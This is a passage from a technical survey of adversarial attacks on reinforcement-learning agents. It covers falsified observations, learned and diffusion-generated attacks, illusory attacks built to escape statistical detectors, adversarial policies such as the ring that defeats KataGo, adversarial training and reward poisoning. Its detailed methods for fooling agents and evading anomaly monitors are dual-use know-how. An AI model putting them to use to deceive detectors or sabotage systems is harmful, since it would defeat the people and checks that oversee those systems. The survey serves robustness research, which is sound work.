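An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but a wrong action may do an agent no harm or make it fail completely. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore measure an attack by how much it reduces the agent's return. They also point out that the attacker can decide at every step whether to attack, which gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible timings in an episode of 100 steps.

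### False observations of an unchanged world

The standard model of these attacks comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In their state-adversarial Markov decision process, each step runs as follows:

1. The environment is in a true state s.
2. The attacker shows the agent a false state, chosen from a permitted set B(s).
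3. The agent chooses its action from the false state.
4. The environment applies that action to the true state, which determines the reward and the next state.

A falsified GPS reading, for example, can make a car steer into a wall, even though it does not change the car's actual position. The set B(s) is the perturbation budget, which usually limits how much each number in the observation may change. Zhang and colleagues note that the problem can become trivial without such a limit.

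Once the agent's policy is fixed, finding the best attack is itself a reinforcement-learning problem. The agent and its environment together form a new Markov decision process for the attacker. The attacker's action is the false observation, and the attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The agent's value under the strongest attack then satisfies

V(s) = minimum over s′ in B(s) of the average of [r + γV(next state)],

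where the agent acts on s′ and the environment responds from s. The attacker thus weighs the immediate damage against the position in which the agent will end up.

### One false image at a junction

Suppose a robot has to make ten moves along a corridor to reach an exit. It loses one point per move and earns 20 for reaching the exit. After five moves it comes to a junction, where a wrong turn sends it down a staircase, loses it 100 points and ends the episode. Anywhere else, a wrong turn only bumps the robot into a wall and wastes the move. An episode lasts at most 20 moves, and rewards are not discounted. A false image within the budget can make the robot take any wrong turn.

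| Attack | False images | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| One false image away from the junction | 1 | 9 |
| A false image at every step, always blocking the right move | 20 | −20 |
| One false image at the junction | 1 | −106 |
| 14 false images at the start, then one at the junction | 15 | −120 |

Attacking every step does less harm than showing a single false image at the junction, because it keeps the robot from ever reaching the staircase. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) call such attacks "myopic" in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*. The strongest attack wastes as much of the robot's time as it can, then shows it true images until it reaches the junction. This attack uses 14 more false images than the single-image attack but takes away only 14 more points.

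### Attacks on Atari players

Early experiments used agents that play Atari video games from the screen image. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the fast gradient sign method to every frame in four games. The method needs a correct label, which game frames lack, so they used the action the agent rated highest and changed the pixels to increase the loss for that action. In many cases, changing each pixel value by 0.001 at least halved the agent's score.

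That is about a quarter of one brightness level, so saving the frame as an ordinary image file would erase the change. The attacker has to alter the pixel values after that stage, before they enter the network. With an L1 budget, which permits large changes to a few pixels, the best perturbation for one frame of the table-tennis game Pong added a fake ball below the real one. The attacks also transferred between agents trained with different algorithms, though with less effect.

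Lin and colleagues attacked only when the choice of action seemed to matter. They subtracted the probability of the agent's least preferred action from that of its favourite, and attacked if the difference exceeded a threshold. In Pong, this happens when the ball is near the paddle. They used Carlini and Wagner's method to make the agent take its least preferred action. Across five games, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the score as much as attacking all of them. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) also found that using the agent's estimate of a state's value to time attacks was more efficient than attacking every frame.

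An agent's confidence in an action is an imperfect guide to how much that action matters. The robot in the corridor might be equally confident in every move, although a mistake leaves it one point worse off in most places and 116 points worse off at the junction (the difference between earning 15 more points and losing 101). Some later attacks therefore compare the expected returns of the best and worst actions instead of their probabilities.

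Lin and colleagues also tried to lead agents to a particular state. Their program used a frame-prediction model to compare 2,000 possible action sequences and chose one predicted to end near the target. It then altered the current frame so that the agent would take the first action in that sequence, and planned again from the new state. For targets less than 40 steps away, this worked more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. In the other two, randomly appearing enemies made the future harder to predict.

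### Learning the attack

All of these attackers followed fixed rules. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, instead trained a second network to attack by trial and error. At each step the attacking network outputs a perturbation, the program trims it to the budget, the victim acts, and the attacker receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed. The attacker doesn't need the victim's gradients, but it must run the victim many times. In tests on simulated walking robots, the learned attacker made some of them move backwards, whereas the best earlier attack had only made them stop.

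The method works less well on images. An Atari agent commonly receives four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, so the attacker has to learn to choose 28,224 numbers at every step. PA-AD, a white-box attack by Sun and colleagues, avoids this. A learned "director" plans ahead and chooses which of at most 18 actions the victim should take. An "actor", which needs no learning, then uses the victim's gradients to find a perturbation within the budget that produces this action, as in an ordinary targeted attack on one image.

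The table gives average scores under the same budget for each task. The first two tasks are Atari games with image observations, and the last three are simulated robots whose observations consist of 11 to 111 numbers.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Best fixed-rule attack | Learned attack (Zhang and colleagues) | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Freeway | 34 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
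| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

In Pong, PA-AD turned a perfect score into the worst possible one by changing each pixel value by at most 0.0002, a twentieth of a brightness level. The learned attack had hardly any effect on the two games, at least with the same amount of training as PA-AD, but it did better on HalfCheetah. Testers who cannot inspect the victim's network have to use the learned attack, since PA-AD needs its gradients.

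A weak attack can make an agent look robust, just as it can with a classifier. Zhang and colleagues alternated between training agents and training attackers, and gave the agents a memory of earlier observations. Their most robust Ant agent scored 3,765 under the strongest of six attacks, but PA-AD reduced its score to 220. When Sun and colleagues trained an agent against PA-AD, it scored 2,986 under that attack and 5,469 without any attack.

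### Robust policies and good policies

An agent can fail because its network misreads the observation, or because its policy leaves no room for error. A network that reads every image perfectly would prevent only the first kind of failure. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second with a valley that has two bridges, one short and narrow, the other longer and wide. An agent that sees clearly should take the short one, but in fog the wide one may be better.

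Zhang and colleagues showed the same thing in 2021 in a small grid, without a neural network. The attacker could shift the agent's apparent position by one square, which was enough to send it into a trap repeatedly. A policy that also used earlier observations avoided nearly all the damage.

One common defence penalises a policy during training if a small change in the observation changes its actions. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues justify this with a bound:

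loss of value ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R × D,

where R is the largest possible reward in one step and D is the largest change in action probabilities that the attacker can cause. With γ = 0.99, even a change of 1% allows a loss of 198R. No two returns can differ by more than 200R in any case, so the bound supports the general idea but guarantees almost nothing at realistic discount factors.

The same paper proves that under attack there may be no policy that is best in every state. In an example with three states, the attacker shows the agent the wrong state every time, so a policy that would be ideal without an attacker earns no reward. An agent that acts at random still earns some reward because it ignores its observations.

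More recent theory is less pessimistic. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, allow only perturbations that leave the best action unchanged. Under that condition, one policy can be the best both with and without an attacker. In practice, ordinary training and training against the strongest attacker still led to very different policies:

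| Task | Ordinary training: no attack | Ordinary training: worst attack | Robust training: no attack | Robust training: worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

Robust training reduced the return without an attack by between 32% and 72%. The robust Ant agent has the higher average return only if attackers disturb more than about 44% of episodes, and the robust HalfCheetah agent only if they disturb more than about 74%. Someone who must avoid disasters would choose differently, because the average doesn't show how bad the worst episodes are.

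Li and colleagues attribute the loss to training against a very strong attacker, which creates many mediocre policies that no small adjustment can improve. Training then gets stuck at one of them. They obtained better results, with and without attacks, by varying the attacker's strength. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that an attacker who is too strong can make the task unsolvable during training, while one who is too weak teaches the agent little. The large losses are not inevitable, since the Ant agent that Sun and colleagues trained against PA-AD lost only about 4% of its normal return.

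### When the false image shows a different scene

In most tests on images, the correct answer stays the same because the picture hardly changes. In the state-adversarial model, the correct action stays the same however much the observation changes, because it depends on the true state, which the attacker cannot alter. An attack can therefore count as successful even if nobody could have acted correctly on what the agent saw.

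Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an attack called SHIFT in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates a picture by gradually removing noise, which has learned which frame normally follows a given history. The attack steers this model towards frames that make the agent choose a harmful action, while a second network keeps the frames realistic.

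SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O continues the true history but changes important details. In a driving simulator, it removed the pedestrians and bicycles from a crossing. SHIFT-I continues the false history that the agent has already seen. In the driving example, it showed the agent that the car had passed the crossing when the car was still approaching.

In the road-crossing game Freeway, the team attacked an agent that uses its own diffusion model to clean up its observations. The agent scored 29 points under PGD and PA-AD attacks with a budget of 15/255, but 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. In the driving simulator, an undefended agent's score fell from 40.3 to 9.8 under SHIFT-O and 6.2 under SHIFT-I. These scores are averages over ten runs in which the attacker knew the true state, the agent's policy and its defences.

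When SHIFT is limited to attacking a quarter of the steps, SHIFT-O sends true images at the other steps. In the shooting game Doom, five of six agents under this limited attack kept between 55 and 65 points, compared with 75 for an undefended agent without an attack. SHIFT-I remained much more damaging, but it keeps sending generated images between attacks so that what the agent sees stays consistent, which means the agent never sees a true image again after the first attack.

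A careful human driver who saw the empty crossing on a screen would also drive on. Like the ultrasound commands that would fool a perfect speech recogniser, these images would fool an agent with perfect vision. They show how much damage someone can do by controlling the camera signal, but they are weak evidence of a fault in the network. A change of a twentieth of a brightness level that makes an agent lose every point in Pong is much stronger evidence.

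A small perturbation budget therefore both hides the attack and leaves the agent enough information to act correctly. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the perturbation's norm expressly to rule out replacing whole observations, and *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) excludes the diffusion attacks from its threat model. A defence tested only within such a budget may still fail against SHIFT.

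### Sequences that break the laws of physics

A sequence of observations can be implausible even if an attacker changes each one only slightly. Suppose a sensor reports the position of a robot arm 100 times a second, and an attacker may shift each reading by one centimetre. If the shifts alternate between left and right, a stationary arm appears to move at two metres per second and reverse direction at every reading. Each reading is plausible on its own, but no real arm moves like that. Many papers on attacks still define "imperceptible" one step at a time. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, sets an L2 limit on each perturbation.

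A detector can also add up evidence that is too weak to notice at any single step. If each observation is 1.01 times as likely under an attack as without one, 500 observations together are about 145 times as likely.

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, therefore limit the statistical difference between normal and attacked episodes. They look for the attack that lowers the return most while

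KL(normal sequences, attacked sequences) ≤ a chosen threshold.

The sequences consist of everything the agent observes and does. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only if they are identical. At a threshold of zero, no detector that relies on these sequences can do better than guessing.

In the simplest example, an episode starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and the right action depends on the state. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the agent's expected return from 1 to 0. But the agent then sees A in two thirds of episodes instead of one third, which makes the attack detectable. An undetectable attacker always reports B when the state is A, and reports A half the time when the state is B. The agent still sees A in a third of episodes, although two thirds of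 all reports are false. The agent's expected return is then 1/6, so this attack does less damage than always reporting the wrong state.

For longer tasks, the attacker can choose a false starting state, simulate how that state would change in response to the agent's real actions, and show the agent the simulation. In a pole-balancing task, the attacker can show a pole leaning left when the real one leans right. The agent's corrections then steady the simulated pole but let the real one fall.

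Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their illusory attacks in four simulated control tasks, with a detector set to raise false alarms in 3% of normal cases. The detector caught earlier attacks almost every time but rarely caught the illusory ones. The earlier attacks did more damage overall, and the illusory ones scored higher only because the team counted no damage in episodes where the detector raised the alarm. This scoring is reasonable if an alarm stops the machine in time, but not if the harm occurs first.

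Ten people also watched videos of two of the tasks. They recognised the earlier attacks as suspicious but flagged the illusory ones about as often as normal episodes. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

*Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) reports similar tests on LeWorldModel, which predicts its next observation and measures "surprise" as the prediction error. A single false frame raised the error at least 23-fold and set off the alarm in all 498 clips. A consistent false sequence was harder to detect. It raised the error 2.8- to 5.6-fold and set off the alarm in 42% to 59% of clips, at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. Franzmeyer's attackers escaped detection more often, partly because the team had matched their threshold to the detector's sensitivity.

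The surprise test does not cover the goal image, which the user supplies to show LeWorldModel what to work towards. The system makes no prediction about this image, so an attacker can alter it without causing any prediction error.

### Would a real attacker bother?

Someone who can rewrite every observation may have simpler ways to do harm, such as blocking the signal or sending commands directly to the motors. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) describes an attacker that learns when to jam a controller's signal, without falsifying anything. In simulations of a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a small drone, the attacker crashed all 12 combinations of machine and controller every time. Even jamming at regular intervals crashed one of the pendulum set-ups in 97% of runs.

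Jamming is easier to notice, however. A delivery robot that loses its camera signal can stop, while one that receives a believable false image gets no signal that it should. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged industrial machinery, as evidence that capable attackers try to avoid detection. Subtle false observations are therefore most useful against machines that have a safe way to stop. A drone in flight may have none, and jamming may be enough to bring it down.

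Attackers need less knowledge of the agent than the early white-box tests gave them. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker has only recordings of the task being done safely and never sees the controller's parameters. But the attacker must still read and change the observation at every step before it reaches the controller, and getting that access is probably the harder part of the attack.

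Zhang and colleagues also justify the tests by treating the attacker as a stand-in for the worst possible sensor error, so no opponent needs access to the system. But sensor errors are not chosen to do the most harm. Random noise of the same size left Pong and Freeway scores unchanged and reduced the Ant agent's return by only 7%, though it reduced the Hopper agent's by a third. For anyone more worried about faulty sensors than about opponents, these figures are more relevant than the attack results.

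If the main danger is an attacker who controls the sensor signal, protecting the signal may achieve more than retraining the network. Franzmeyer and colleagues call for better protection of observation channels. An independent sensor would also help, because an imaginary sequence like SHIFT-I's can drift far from reality. According to Sun and colleagues, an agent that receives even one true observation before the harm occurs can detect the attack.

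## Hostile opponents and altered environments: attacks made within the rules

An attacker needs access to the data passing from the sensor to the agent to falsify what the agent sees. A rival in a game or another driver on the road has no such access, but can still influence what the agent sees by moving. For example, a pedestrian can step in front of a car's camera but cannot add noise to the image or make a building disappear.

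*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed that this influence can be enough to defeat an agent. An adversarial policy takes only legal actions in an environment it shares with another agent, the victim, and the attacker trains it solely to make the victim fail. Because the victim's policy stays fixed, finding the best attack is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, as it is with false observations. Here the attacker receives its own rewards, such as a point for winning. It must play against the victim many times but does not need the victim's parameters.

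The rules of the game limit an adversarial policy, as a perturbation budget limits an attack on an image. The policy has no original input to perturb, and everything the victim observes is true.

A cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors is a sign that a policy is adversarial in this sense. The attacker beats the victim, the victim beats some third player, and the third player beats the attacker. The attacker is then not a better player in general, so it must be exploiting a weakness of that victim. A win over the victim is not enough evidence by itself, because a stronger player would win too.

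### Wrestlers that win by falling over

Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that another group had trained to control simulated robots in two-player contests. In one, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. In another, a kicker shoots at a goalkeeper, and in a third, two sumo wrestlers each try to stay standing longer than the other. The agents had practised against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps, while each attacker trained for 20 million.

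The attacking blocker and goalkeeper dropped to the ground and lay in contorted positions instead of learning to block or save, and the runner fell over without any contact. To find out why, the team hid the opponent's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed value.

| Opponent | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blind runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
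| Attacking blocker | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker but almost always beat the attacker. The attacker had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner saw, since physically blocking the way would have stopped a blind runner too. The runner's task was still easy, because it could have won by ignoring the attacker.

Unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the result. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games against the runner. But they won 30% to 50% of the penalty shoot-outs, so the attacking goalkeeper's success is less striking.

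In sumo, a wrestler that falls loses at once, so the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of bouts, fewer than ordinary opponents did. Its success rate was much lower still when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the attacker controlling less information, since 15 numbers describe a four-legged opponent's joint positions, compared with 24 for a two-legged opponent. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

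Training the runner further against the attacking blocker reduced the blocker's win rate to about 10%. A runner trained only against the attacker could no longer deal with normal blockers, and one trained against both lost to the normal blocker about ten percentage points more often than before. The team then trained new attackers against the improved runners. These won at least as often as the first attacker originally had, but by lying where the runner would trip over them, which is much closer to ordinary blocking.

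### A ring of stones that defeats KataGo

The simulated wrestlers were clumsy by human standards, so more skill might have removed their weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available. Go players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search program then explores possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions considered per move. The team estimated that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

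The team trained its attacker as follows:

1. Start with a network that plays at random.
2. Play against a frozen copy of KataGo, and learn only from the attacker's own moves.
3. While searching for a move, ask KataGo's network how it would reply. Ordinary Go programs assume that the opponent thinks as they do.
4. Begin with an early, weak version of KataGo. When the attacker wins often enough, switch to a stronger version, and later let KataGo search more.

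The third step requires gray-box access, because the attacker must be able to run KataGo's network on any position but does not need to see its parameters.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It left a few stray stones inside KataGo's territory, waited for KataGo to pass, and then passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained enemy stones. The team fixed this by forbidding KataGo to pass while the result could still change, and the attacker lost the next 1,000 games.

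A second attacker, trained against the corrected program, found a deeper fault. It gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the group. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the threat only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Human amateurs beat the attacker, although they would have no chance against KataGo.

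Without further training, the same attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs and so should win almost none. It was also at a disadvantage because it still planned its moves around KataGo's replies.

The attack transferred much better when a person carried it out, probably because a person who understands the idea can adapt it to each opponent's replies. One member of the team, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. The player even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat virtually anyone. Other people have since used the ring to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

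### Three defences and their new attackers

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began to include positions from the ring attack in its training, at first in 0.08% of the games it played against itself. By May 2023 KataGo had largely learned to cope with the original attacker. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games against that attacker without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the improved network at 4,096 visits.

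*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two further defences. The first was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. The second was a Go program trained from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The team tried this because KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might make a large ring hard to recognise.

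| Defence | Games won by earlier attackers | Games won by new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 network | 0% | 91% at 512 visits; 65% at 4,096 |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 network | – | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% at 512 visits; 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

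Where a row gives two figures for new attackers, each figure belongs to a different attacker. The visit counts are those of the defending program, and they greatly affect the results. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096.

Two of the defended programs coped with the attacks they had already faced, and the third, the transformer, coped with the original attack, but all three lost to new attacks. Several of the new attackers took far less computation to produce than their victims. The one that won 91% of its games took 6% as much, and the one that won 81% took less than 5%.

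Most of the new attacks were also variations on the ring. The exception, with the 91% win rate, gets KataGo to give up two stones as if it could recapture them, although a rule against repeating a board position forbids this. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the research, a KataGo developer stresses that the attack on the transformer and the 81% attack still target ring-shaped groups, and doubts that the particular variant matters much. The similarity of the attacks makes the failure more serious, because people see the variations as much alike and find them about equally easy to handle, whereas the programs had to learn each one separately.

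Because the transformer also lost, convolutional networks are unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training, because a program that plays only against itself may never face an opponent that builds such positions on purpose.

The results on computation are less discouraging. During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. A full defence might therefore be possible with a much larger collection of attacks, if researchers could find each one with less computation.

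### What follows from the Go result

KataGo plays far better than any human in ordinary games, yet loses almost every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat. Wang and colleagues infer that high average performance does not ensure good worst-case performance. Their inference is stronger because Go is a favourable setting for robustness. The rules limit the choice of moves, and KataGo trained entirely on games against an opponent trying to win.

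KataGo was frozen during the attacks, so it kept repeating the same mistake, whereas a person who lost a large group this way would be on guard in the next game. Gleave and colleagues defend this setup on the grounds that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, because retraining could introduce new faults. Updating KataGo also did not end the attacks. But each new attacker again trained against a frozen copy, so these experiments do not show how well a program would do if it kept learning during the attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest such a defence for future work.

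The attack also works when KataGo searches much more. Wang and colleagues raised the limit to a million visits per move, and the attacker won 82% of 50 games. At ten million it won 72% of 50, though with so few games that figure could easily be off by more than ten points. That much search takes over an hour per move on high-end home computers, so it is hardly a practical defence. More search does reduce losses, especially once the network has trained against attacks. The May 2023 network lost 47% of games to the retrained attacker at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, although the second figure comes from only 40 games.

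The result is weakest as evidence about other kinds of system. Most of the affected programs learned in much the same way, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The experiments do show that a very strong player can have a serious fault that ordinary use does not reveal. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the team knows, nobody had exploited the ring before.

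### Newer attacks in chess and traffic

Training a full opponent takes a lot of computation, and some newer methods avoid it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches for situations in which a policy does badly and keeps a varied collection of them. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models that generate chess moves. Its attacker plays only legal moves, choosing at each turn the one that makes the model most likely to reply with an illegal move. An illegal move is an unambiguous failure, so there is no need to determine whether the attacker was simply the better player.

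*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) kept the trained opponent but had a language model, GPT-4o, write its reward. In the sumo game, the reward included points for standing firmly and for unbalancing the victim. The model proposed four reward formulas per round, and the best one guided the next round. With extra training on the moments when a mistake does the victim the most harm, attackers won 65% of sumo bouts, 85% of runner games and 91% of penalties. Attackers that learned only from winning and losing, as in Gleave's method, won 37%, 51% and 68%. The gain may partly reflect a weak comparison, because Gleave's own attacking blocker had won 86%.

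In three motorway tasks, such as merging from a slip road, the success rate rose from 27–33% to 54–60%. These figures are harder to interpret than wins in a contest. Gleave and colleagues had avoided driving because it requires cooperation, and even the best possible driver may be unable to avoid someone determined to cause a crash.

### Forces, friction and altered surroundings

An attacker can also change how the environment responds to the agent's actions. For example, the floor may become slippery, a gust may hit a drone, a motor may react late, or an open corridor may be blocked. The agent's observations are still accurate, within the limits of its sensors, but an action that used to work may now fail. In a Markov decision process, this attack changes the transition probabilities.

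Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, use such an attacker in training. Their aim was to prepare robots for the differences between a simulator and the real world, and they treat these differences as extra forces. Higher friction, for instance, acts like a force against the direction of movement. The agent's policy μ and the adversary's policy ν then have opposite goals:

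maximise over μ: minimum over ν of R(μ, ν),

where R is the agent's return. The program trains the agent for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary against the fixed agent, and repeats. The second half of each cycle can also serve as a test of a finished agent.

The adversary could push the simulated robots only at certain points, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper, and only up to a set strength. It learned to time its pushes. When a cart balancing an upright pole was moving fast, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to stay under the pole and risked running out of track. A push the other way would have let the cart slow down.

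Policies trained in this way performed better than ordinary ones when the team changed the robots' mass or the friction of the ground. They also lost little performance when no adversary was present. The best two-legged walker scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 after ordinary training, and the best hopper scored 3,590, compared with 3,614. However, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites evidence that the alternating training can be unstable even in simple linear systems.

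A common alternative, domain randomisation, draws the conditions at random and trains the agent to do well on average. Suppose a robot can walk fast, scoring 100 points on a dry floor and 0 on ice, or carefully, scoring 70 on a dry floor and 60 on ice. If 10% of the training floors are icy, the fast walk averages 90 points and the careful walk 69, so domain randomisation favours the fast walk, and it would do so until a third of the floors were icy. An adversary that can choose the floor always chooses ice against the fast walker, so max-min training favours the careful walk however rare ice is. The developer's estimate of how often each condition occurs therefore affects the outcome of domain randomisation, whereas the outcome of max-min training depends on which conditions the developer allows at all.

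### When the task becomes impossible

That second choice is difficult, because an adversary with enough freedom can prevent any agent from succeeding. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, give the example of a warehouse robot whose adversary puts goods out of reach or blocks a vital corridor for good. A failure there says nothing about the robot. They call an environment θ feasible if

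maximum over policies π of R(π, θ) ≥ λ,

where λ is the lowest return the developer would expect from an agent that acted perfectly.

Their "Lava World" shows what happens without this condition. An agent stands on a small platform surrounded by lava and looks for a goal it cannot see. It loses one point per step, for up to 20 steps. If it steps into the lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends. The adversary learns to put the goal in the lava every time. The agent then learns to jump in immediately, because it would lose more points in a failed search. Placing the goal at random produces the same behaviour, because most possible positions are in the lava.

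Lanier and colleagues let the adversary propose any environment but penalise it heavily for infeasible ones. The agent then learned to search the platform. They check whether an environment is feasible by training a separate agent on it alone, which quickly comes to require a lot of computation.

Checking that each environment is feasible can still allow unfair attacks. Suppose a prize is behind one of two identical doors, and opening the wrong one ends the episode. Each placement of the prize is feasible, because an agent trained only on that placement would know which door to open. But an agent that faces both placements cannot be sure of succeeding. A fair test therefore compares the agent with the best single policy for the whole range of environments, given what an agent can observe.

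A fixed limit on the adversary's strength has another drawback, because the same disturbance can be harmless in one place and fatal in another. A strong gust hardly matters to a robot in an open field but makes a narrow bridge impossible to cross. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* therefore ties the limit to what the agent can still achieve. If N is the best possible return without an attack and W is the best possible return under the strongest attack, a permitted attack must satisfy

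best possible return under the attack ≥ W + α(N − W)

for every state and action. With N = 100, W = 0 and α = 0.3, an agent that responded perfectly could still earn at least 30 points. On the bridge, this rules out all but weak gusts.

In a small grid with altered movements, a planner that prepared for the unrestricted worst case avoided the path to the goal, but with α = 0.3 it reached the goal. However, the paper tests neural networks only against false observations and leaves altered dynamics to later work.

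For neural networks, nobody knows the best possible return, so the method estimates it from a slightly older copy of the agent being trained. This estimate works well for training because the attacks become harder as the agent improves. In a test, it could hide a weakness in the agent, because an attack that the agent could still learn to handle would count as too strong.

A tester therefore needs evidence that does not depend on the agent under test. The Go experiments provided it because amateurs could beat the attacker, and the runner experiment provided it because the blind runner won. If a robot falls on a slippery floor, the tester can train a second robot on that floor. If the second robot learns to walk, the first robot's fall is a real failure. If it also falls, the tester still cannot tell whether the first robot's fall is a real failure, because the floor may be impossible to walk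 on or the second robot's training may have been inadequate.

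## Falsified rewards and training conditions: testing how an agent learns

The reward guides training, but a trained agent normally chooses its actions from its observations alone. Nakanishi and colleagues note that the reward does not directly affect a finished policy, so falsifying it after training changes nothing. Testers therefore use attacks on the reward to test the learning process, by training an agent under attack and examining the policy it learns.

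In reward poisoning, the attacker replaces the true reward r with r + δ so that the learner adopts either a specific target policy or any policy that performs badly. The perturbation budget may limit the largest change to a single reward, the sum of all changes, or the number of rewards changed. The tester checks how often the agent acts as the attacker intended, or measures its return under the true rewards.

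A few agents do use rewards after training. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies agents that take recent rewards as input and adapt to a new task without changing their parameters. A false reward can mislead these agents immediately. In one example, the attacker raised the apparent reward at a goal from 2 to 3, and the agent learned to ignore the change only after another round of adversarial training.

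### Two actions and the cost of swapping them

Suppose a learner chooses repeatedly between two actions with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, and an attacker wants the second to look better by 0.1. The attacker must shift the difference between the rewards by 0.5, and can do this by lowering the first by 0.5, raising the second by 0.5, or changing each by 0.25, which leaves them at 0.75 and 0.85.

The even split keeps the individual changes smallest, but their total depends on how often each action occurs. In the table, the recorded data come from someone who usually took the better action, while the live learner soon takes the second action more often.

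| Change | Largest single change | Total, recorded data (first action 9,900 times, second 100) | Total, live learning (first action 100 times, second 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the first | 0.5 | 4,950 | 50 |
| Change both | 0.25 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Raise the second | 0.5 | 50 | 4,950 |

An attacker who falsifies rewards in recorded data needs the least tampering when targeting an action that rarely appears. If the agent is learning live, the attacker can tamper least by penalising the action that the agent is about to abandon. This attack takes less tampering against a good learner, because it quickly stops trying an action that looks bad.

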